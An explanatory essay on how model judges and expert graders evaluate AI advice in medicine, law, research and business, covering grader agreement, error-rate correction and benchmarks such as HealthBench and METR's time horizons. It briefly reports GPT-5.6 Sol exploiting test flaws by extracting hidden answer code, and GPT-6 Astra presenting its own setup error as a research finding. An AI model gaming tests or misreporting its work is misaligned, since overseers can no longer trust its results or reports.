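Agreement was lowest when experts judged which of two research reports was better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked reports on computer science questions, taking 45 to 50 minutes to compare three. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the model judge matched the experts on 51.6%. Some of the disagreement between experts came from pairs that one expert called a tie and the other did not. Agreement was higher when the researchers considered only three systems of clearly different quality.

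The experts also seemed to value different things. One expert's preferences followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Asking a third litigator won't settle that kind of disagreement.

Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the experts knew the subject. "Near" experts graded reports on existing questions in or close to their field, while "deep" experts wrote questions about their own research and graded the results. The judge matched the near experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only 60 pairs in the near group and 75 in the deep group. The judge also agreed more with the deep experts on one of the individual criteria, whether each paragraph was relevant. If the overall difference is real, a judge that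 does well against general lawyers could do worse against specialists in the relevant kind of injury.

| | What the graders decided | Experts with each other | Model judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, closed questions | Whether the answer matches a key | – | Over 95% (kappa 0.89 to 0.92) |
| Kang and colleagues, open questions | Whether the answer means the same as a key | – | 88.5% (kappa 0.81) |
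| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a medical term is correct | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.69 with the majority |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Whether an answer makes a given claim | Kappa 0.48 | Kappa 0.59 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Which report is better | 55.0% | 51.6% |

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the observed error rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 memos, 100 of them bad, and a grader flags 80% of the bad memos and 10% of the good ones. The grader flags 80 bad memos and 90 good ones, so the observed error rate is 17% when the true rate is 10%.

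To recover the true rate, subtract the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

true rate = (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 7% / 70% = 10%

This works because the observed rate would be 10% if no memos were bad and 80% if all of them were. An observed 17% is a tenth of the way from 10% to 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model judges and estimating the two rates from a sample of answers that people have labeled.

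The correction also matters when comparing models. If a second model's true error rate were 5%, this grader would flag 13.5% of its memos, so a model with half as many bad memos would look only slightly better. The formula can't identify which memos are bad. More than half of the 170 flagged memos are good, and a lawyer would still have to read them all to tell which.

The corrected figure is sensitive to errors in the estimates behind it. An observed rate of 17% would imply a true rate of 7.4% if the false-alarm rate were 12%, but 12.5% if it were 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that weak graders make this sensitivity much worse. If a grader flags 40% of bad memos and 30% of good ones, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

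*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. If it had called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. But 3 mistakes in 94 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, which would put the corrected figure anywhere from about 10% down to 1%. Estimating a low error rate therefore takes a large sample of labeled good answers.

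The method also assumes that the grader's two rates are the same for the labeled sample and for everything else. That is doubtful when a tester calibrates a judge on one model's memos and uses it on another's. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them as correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Afrasyab found a similar but less certain tendency after adjusting for each judge's overall leniency. Using a separate labeled sample for each model would avoid the problem but require more labeling.

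### When there is no true label

A detection rate of 80% means that the grader flags 80 of every 100 bad memos. To measure it, someone must first sort memos into good and bad. If half of all experienced litigators would refuse the $80,000 and half would accept it, a memo that recommends refusing belongs in neither group, so there is no true value for the formula to recover.

Testers often handle this by treating the majority verdict as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a single correct label may not exist where raters have principled disagreements. In that case, the resulting figure estimates how often that particular panel would reject the model's work. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians marked the same 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One found over-commitment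 in 48% and the other in 30%. A judge's corrected rate would therefore be near 48% or near 30%, depending on which clinician it was corrected toward.

The correction still makes sense for the checkable parts of a memo, such as its deadlines and citations. For the rest, a tester can report how the experts split on each memo. Suppose ten litigators mark 100 memos from each of two models. For model A, two of the ten object to every memo. For model B, nobody objects to 80 of the memos and everybody objects to the other 20. On average, 20% of the litigators object to a memo from either model, but A's memos may contain nothing worse than advice that lawyers disagree about, while a fifth of B's are clearly bad. A majority vote would hide the objections to A's memos by giving A an error rate of zero.

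Evaluations should report serious harm separately, because a missed filing deadline is much worse for a client than a debatable recommendation. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had medical experts in India rate 59 chatbot answers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The experts agreed only moderately about correctness (kappa 0.45) and hardly at all about communication (0.14). The researchers therefore also counted answers with an average rating of at least 2.5 as having serious problems, and found two for correctness and none for safety.

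With so few answers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Averaging the ratings could also exclude an answer that most experts rated as badly as possible. If two experts gave an answer the worst rating and a third gave it the best, the average would be 2.33 and the answer wouldn't count. For high-stakes advice, it seems safer to report every answer that any expert considered dangerous, and how many of the others agreed.

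### Is matching the experts good enough?

Many studies justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and experts, within the range for pairs of experts, and concludes that this supports using the judges at scale. OpenAI's grader for HealthBench passed a similar comparison with physicians. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, but the comparison covered only ten pairs of reports.

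If the judge and the experts make mistakes independently, equal agreement does imply equal accuracy. Suppose every memo is in fact either good or bad, and each expert gets 80% of them right. Two experts will then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a judge will match an expert that often only if it is also right 80% of the time.

Graders' mistakes often aren't independent, however. Suppose 20 of 100 memos rely on a false belief about juries that most litigators share. The experts and an AI judge trained on litigators' writing agree in passing all 20. If they grade the other 80 correctly, the error rate they report is 20 percentage points too low. Adding experts who share the belief won't help. The tester would need outside evidence, such as actual verdicts or memos in which the tester planted errors.

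Agreement figures also don't show the direction of disagreements. Suppose two litigators grade 100 memos and disagree about 10, with each failing five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the memos and report the same error rate. If an AI judge passes 10 memos that one litigator fails and agrees with her on the rest, agreement is still 90%, but its grades give an error rate 10 points lower than hers. Afrasyab's judges mostly erred by being too lenient. Compared with the majority of three human raters, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 replies and too strict on one. The sample was small and Afrasyab was one of the raters, but all four judges were also clearly more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

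The comparison must also use the same standard for the AI judge and the experts. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 and the physicians had 0.61, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The judge's kappa measures agreement with a majority, which is less erratic than any one person. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71, slightly higher than the judge's.

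Model judges that agree with one another may share a bias too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared model and human ratings of legal analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the three model judges and 0.09 among the three people, yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. Because the people agreed so little, their average is an unreliable standard, and the weak correlation doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. *LitReview Arena* (2026) provides stronger evidence because its experts agreed well on the overall usefulness of literature reviews. Its two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The paper suggests that both judges favored fluent, well-formatted text. In Afrasyab's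 study, the stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four judges had approved.

A judge can still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as comparing versions of a chatbot, especially if someone reads the cases where it disagrees with the experts. An early version of Jha and colleagues' judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalized "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked India-specific guidance as wrong. The researchers gave it the relevant guidelines and told it to check claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge, and its verdicts moved much closer to the experts'. They then used the judge to compare versions of their chatbot and left the final safety assessment to clinicians. Such checks are not routine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that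 36 of 49 studies did not report testing their judge for bias.

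## Expert-graded advice in medicine and law

There is more evidence about graded advice in medicine than in law, because physicians have written tens of thousands of criteria for grading medical advice. To find out whether exam scores predict the quality of advice, researchers have to test the same models on both. Much of the evidence doesn't come from such tests. A finding that a model's advice beats doctors' advice, for example, shows how good the advice is by a human standard, but not whether the model's exam score predicted it.

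### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading replies to them. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, but a language model generated most of the conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests.

Each criterion adds or subtracts points. A judge model marks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who fears needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. A reply gains 5 points for explaining why patients need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear, and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that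 earns every point and loses none gets 22 out of 22. If it also invents clinical information, it gets 14 out of 22, or 64%.

OpenAI's o3, the best model when HealthBench launched, averaged 60% on the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Only a third of the criteria concern accuracy, and 39% concern completeness, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of o3's replies were wrong. If a model gets 95% on a medical exam and 60% on HealthBench, the difference doesn't measure how much its error rate rose, because only the exam score gives an error rate.

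Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and a doctor who sends three correct sentences will miss most of the points for completeness. The scores of physicians who had a model's replies to work from are more informative. They improved on replies from September 2024 models and scored 31%, but with replies from April 2025 models they scored 48%, compared with 49% for the models alone. The format explains little of that last result, although the physicians may still have seen little reason to add every detail that the criteria reward.

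### The worst of several replies

HealthBench also measures worst-case performance. A tester scores several replies to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages the lowest scores across questions.

Suppose that model A scores 65% on 19 of every 20 replies and 10% on the other, while model B always scores 60%. A has the higher average, 62%. But in 16 attempts at the same question, A has a 56% chance of giving at least one bad reply, so its worst-of-16 score averages only 34%, while B's is still 60%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's newer models did much better on this measure than its older ones, but that the company thought more work was needed.

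A patient who asks model A once has a 5% chance of a bad reply, not 56%, so the worst-of-16 score exaggerates the risk to any one person. The score is more relevant to a company with many users. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asked one question and one reply in 1,000 was dangerous, 230,000 people would get a dangerous reply every week, and the average score would hardly change.

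The measure can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, since the worst reply is then no worse than the others. HealthBench Consensus, another part of HealthBench, may be better at finding such mistakes. It uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviors such as sending someone to emergency care. OpenAI reported failure rates of 8% for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Inspect Evals reran the test on 250 conversations with a cheaper judge, the rates were 19% to 22%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still the worst of the three, but the two runs would give a hospital very different estimates of how often a model misses an emergency.

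Some tests instead set a minimum standard for each reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to replies below a threshold of 10 criteria. This penalizes thin replies, but a reply could still earn credit after failing a critical criterion, such as one about calling an ambulance.

### HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. The model must write the next reply, and physicians wrote the marking criteria for each case. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder. The launch scores were as follows:

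| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and web access, so this is a stronger human baseline than HealthBench's. The product built around GPT-5.4 raised its score by 10.9 points. Choosing among the three best models on their own made less difference, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 4.3 points apart.

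OpenAI wrote the test, sells the product that came first, and chose GPT-5.4, the same model that produced the winning replies, to grade them. OpenAI also uses both HealthBench tests to measure its progress in health, which gives it a reason to develop models that do well on them. But choosing cases that expose models' weaknesses probably made the comparison with physicians harder for the models.

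*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a study by an outside group, has since repeated the test with newer models, running 22 models eight times on each case with the same judge. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61 on each of five kinds of work, such as diagnosis and treatment planning, so its overall score must be well above the physicians' 43.7. This confirms that OpenAI's models do very well on the test, but it doesn't confirm that a different judge would agree.

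### From exams to advice, and from advice to action

Medical exams can no longer rank the best models. The InclusionMed team ran eight models on three tests of medical knowledge and left all three tests out of its index because at least three models scored 85 or higher on each. It also left out the original HealthBench because the eight models' scores were too close together, even though some were much weaker than others on the remaining tests.

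The index includes DxFiles, a set of 312 hospital cases with known final diagnoses. A response passes only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports any other diagnoses it lists. The team published each model's average score across DxFiles and HealthBench Professional, and its HealthBench Professional scores by kind of work. These figures allow a rough estimate of the top ten models' overall scores on each test. The estimated scores have a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation falls to about 0.6 without GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which did very well on both tests and were graded by OpenAI's own models. This is moderate evidence that the ranking of models carries over from diagnosis to written advice.

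Models' rankings carried over less well from giving advice to acting on it. In PhysicianBench, a model works in a simulated electronic health record system, where it must find information, take actions such as entering orders, and document them. It completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. The table shows six of the top ten models. The first three columns are HealthBench Professional scores, and the last is the percentage of treatment cases completed in PhysicianBench.

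| | Medical understanding | Safety and ethics | Treatment planning | Treatment cases in PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 44.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 36.4 | 51.5 | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 21.0 | 39.1 | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.6 | 23.3 | 34.3 | 53.3% |

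Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two treatment columns is only 0.07. OpenAI's two models account for most of the mismatch. They came first and second in treatment planning on OpenAI's test, but seventh and ninth on the treatment cases in PhysicianBench. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.63.

OpenAI may have trained its models toward the kind of reply its own test rewards, or the judge may favor them. The models may also be worse at working in medical software. CHI-Bench, a test of health administration, gives some support to this last explanation, since GPT-6 Astra completed 16% of its cases, compared with 25% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Ten models is a small sample, and the team selected them for high overall scores, which can hide a correlation that exists among models in general.

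The table also shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched GPT-6 Astra on medical understanding but scored 26 points lower on safety and ethics. A hospital that compared the two only on medical knowledge would miss this difference.

All ten models scored highest on communicating with patients, with a median of 69.1. Medical calculation had the lowest median, 47.0, even though its answers are the easiest to check. Each category has only about 30 cases, and the calculation cases may have been harder. Still, a buyer who expected models to be better at calculation than at communicating with patients would have checked the wrong replies.

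Rankings matter little if the models are about equally good. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* tested ten models on hard treatment decisions and did not find a reliable ranking among them. Their responses fully agreed with the reference answers 49.1% to 63.0% of the time, depending on the model. Average agreement was 56.4% on the main measure and 45.5% when omissions counted against the models. Most of the omissions were details that the prompt hadn't asked for, and the prompt limited the explanation to 50 words.

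### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have long had a way to test judgment on questions that divide experts. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes how to write such a test and score it against a panel. In one question, for example, a doctor might suspect a blood clot in a patient's lung and then learn that the patient's oxygen level is normal. The test-taker chooses whether this makes a clot much less likely, less likely, neither more nor less likely, more likely or much more likely.

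The usual scoring method accounts for disagreement among the panelists by giving full credit for their most popular answer and partial credit for the others, in proportion to how many panelists chose them. If six of ten physicians answer "less likely", three answer "neither" and one answers "much less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. The two answers that no one chose earn nothing.

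McCoy and colleagues built a test of 750 such questions and published their results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores of 67.8% for o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The models often matched or outscored the students but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians.

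These scores were much lower than models usually get on multiple-choice exams, partly because of how the answers were scored. A panelist chosen at random would average only 77% on the clot question, so a score of 68% is much closer to an expert's than it seems.

The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview scored 58.5% and GPT-4o 63.6%, although o1-preview had done better on other medical tests. Models trained to reason at length don't always score lower, since o3 is also a reasoning model and came first.

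The reasoning models chose the extreme options too often and treated new information as relevant when it should have changed nothing. McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the test compares the models' answers with the panel's, not with what was actually wrong with the patient.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* avoids this problem because its questions have right answers. It measured a model's confidence by how often the model gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Even the best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how overconfident the leading models of late 2026 are.

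### Diagnosis at the start of a case

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how well models diagnose patients from little information. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models and concluded that they are very good at naming a final diagnosis from complete data but "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". In a study published in *Science*, however, OpenAI's o1 had its clearest advantage over physicians at that stage. It got 67.1% of diagnoses right when emergency patients had just arrived, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may now be useful for second opinions early in a patient's care.

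Both findings can be true, because people also do worse with less information. A model that gets 90% right with full test results and 67% without them is weaker at the start of a case, before the results are in, even if doctors' accuracy falls further, from 88% to 53%. The comparison with doctors is useful to a hospital choosing between the two. A patient who can only ask a chatbot needs to know how often it is right without test results, which in this case is 67% of the time.

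*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's critique of the *Science* study, points out that the gap was no longer statistically significant after the patients had a full workup. It also argues that the scoring rewards long lists of possible diagnoses without penalizing the wrong ones. A long list would help most when little is known. In five of the study's six experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier publications with different cases and graders. The emergency experiment avoids this problem because the doctors and the model had the same patients.

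Google's diagnostic model, AMIE, also outperformed doctors who had no AI help. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it listed the correct diagnosis more often on more than 300 published cases, even though the doctors had test results and AMIE had only the patient's history. The score again depends on whether the correct diagnosis is listed, but a doctor must also decide which of the listed conditions to treat first.

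### A model alone and a person using it

A model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person who asks. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied this in a randomized trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read one of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They then named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

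EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The models were therefore almost 39 points less accurate at deciding what to do about a condition than at naming it, even when no human was involved. The tasks aren't equally strict, since a model can name several conditions but must pick one action. Even so, a tester who measured only diagnosis would have badly overestimated the quality of the models' advice.

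Most of the models' diagnostic accuracy was lost when people used them, partly because people often didn't know what information to give, according to the University of Oxford. They also struggled to tell good information from bad in the replies, and small changes in wording produced very different answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that standard tests and simulated patients failed to predict these problems.

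The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, as OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Instant. But in *InclusionMed*, gathering and clarifying information was still the weakest of eight skills for seven of the top ten models. A client who asks about an $80,000 offer may not think to mention that she injured the same knee five years ago. Without a follow-up question about earlier injuries, the advice she gets could be wrong even if every statement of law in it is correct.

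### Legal research tools

Legal publishers began selling AI research tools with promises such as "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of them in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study of Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 but much more often than the promises implied. These rates are per answer, so they aren't comparable with HalluHard's legal rates, which are per claim.

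Results in 2025 were more favorable to AI. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests models, gave the same 200 questions to ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of practicing lawyers. Law firms and academics, who didn't know who had written each answer, judged whether it was correct, cited valid sources, and was clear enough to send to a client. Scott (2025) reports that the AI tools outperformed the lawyers overall, but the lawyers did better on questions that needed more nuance.

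The legal products were right on 78% to 81% of the questions, and ChatGPT did about as well. These figures exclude questions that a product didn't answer. All the participants did worse on surveys of the law in all 50 states. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2025), Vals AI also cautioned that the test covers general legal research, not tasks such as drafting pleadings. The test can't show whether the tools in the 2024 study have improved, because none of them took part.

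These results show that AI can match lawyers on some research questions. They don't show that a model's bar exam score predicts its score on legal research, because neither study compared the two.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, used a much stricter standard in 2026. Its Legal Agent Benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. A model must produce work that is ready for a lawyer to review, and a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. The leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*).

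A model can fail 90% of the tasks and still do mostly good work, because a task counts as complete only if it meets every criterion. The benchmark has about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task, so a model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently, would complete only 9% of the tasks. This standard is sensible if any missed criterion could harm the client, as a wrong filing deadline could. But if a lawyer can quickly fix most of the mistakes, the standard counts a useful draft as a failure.

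Harvey has an interest in the results, as OpenAI does in medicine. Neel Guha and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid in law, because good tests are expensive and the most realistic material is confidential. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes their proposals for independent testing. A public body such as the US standards agency could run large tests, while groups with less money could focus on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot.

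Courts have seen more than 1,700 cases involving made-up facts, citations or laws. This count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI or how many mistakes the courts missed.

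## Expert-graded research and business judgment

Researchers and managers often have even less to check a model's work against than doctors and lawyers do, because there is no equivalent of a medical guideline or statute for choosing the next experiment or deciding whether a company should open an office in Germany. In 2026, three organizations gave models this kind of work and had people in the field grade the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research group, used tasks like those their own staff do. Sovrano AI, a company, recruited business professionals to write questions and grade the answers. All three found that models fell short of people on at least some of the work.

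### METR's checkable tasks and judgment tasks

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the results.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of checkable tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

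The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

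The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR (2026) treated cheating. When METR tested it in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement. So even when a program can check an answer, people have to decide what counts as doing the task.

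A long horizon also doesn't mean that people can safely delegate shorter tasks. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and failures are hard to detect. By the earlier penalty formula, 98% is the break-even point when a failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good. A lawyer could easily consider a missed filing deadline that harmful.

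The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The second result shows less if the correct scores came from other people, because a human scorer would then have an advantage simply from thinking like them.

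Press accounts of the design task conflict. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, the rating was "clearly below the bar".

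Faisal's version is probably too strong, because METR's own rating is better evidence than a reporter's paraphrase. The other two statements can both be true if a design can meet a minimum standard but still be one METR wouldn't use. On that reading, the best models have gone from plainly inadequate to barely adequate in a year. That is real progress, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish.

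### Epoch AI's own work

In a more detailed test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

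Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues still count every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if it had come from an employee. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

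GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that a reader could easily miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A checker that went through the report claim by claim might have accepted the 22% figure, because that many runs did fail, and missed that GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted it.

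The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment or learning from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its own graphic style and asked for a chart. Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If the same is true of legal writing, a law firm that asks a model to choose between the model's memo and an associate's could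 send the client the worse one.

Failing every task makes the models look less capable than they are, because Epoch had already removed a task they could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that models pass, models will always fail the ones that remain, however many tasks they have learned to do.

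### Two models that tie on an index

Hong's November results also show that models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch's own tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

A buyer who treated the two models as interchangeable because of the index would have missed a 17-point difference. This difference isn't strictly a reversal in ranking, since the models nearly tied on the index.

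From October's results alone, by contrast, one could have concluded that the index predicted performance at work quite well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, index scores of 166 and 164. Both models scored 65% on Epoch's tasks.

Models that tie overall can have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks but lower on software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. Two models with equal totals could therefore perform very differently for a firm that mostly needs one kind of skill. Different strengths don't fully explain the November gap, though, because the October models also had them and still tied on Epoch's tasks.

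How precisely the 17-point lead is measured also depends on the number of tasks. Hand grading is slow, so tests like Epoch's are small. Suppose such a test has 11 tasks, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The 95% confidence interval for a 17-point average lead then runs from about 0 to 34 points. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the interval runs from about −7 to 41, so the other model could be better. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 25, the interval would run from about 12 to 22.

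A single task can also have a large effect in a test this small. A 17-point average lead over 11 tasks is 187 points in total. If one model led by 80 points on one task, perhaps because the other model misread a file, removing that task would cut the average lead to about 11 points.

Even a precise result would apply only to work like Epoch's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. They also found that it was bad at software engineering, which may partly explain why it did worse on Epoch's work, some of which is coding.

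Epoch's results are good evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can differ on a particular employer's work, but weak evidence about which model is better for a different employer. A law firm choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would learn more from trying both on a few dozen of its old cases than from either ranking.

### EuroExec

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had enough questions to rank models much more precisely. For their benchmark, *EuroExec*, 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question is about 200 words long and sets a goal in a specific place, with at least one complication. For example, a personnel decision in Germany might need to go through the works council, which represents a company's employees. Whoever wrote a question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10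 things a good answer should do.

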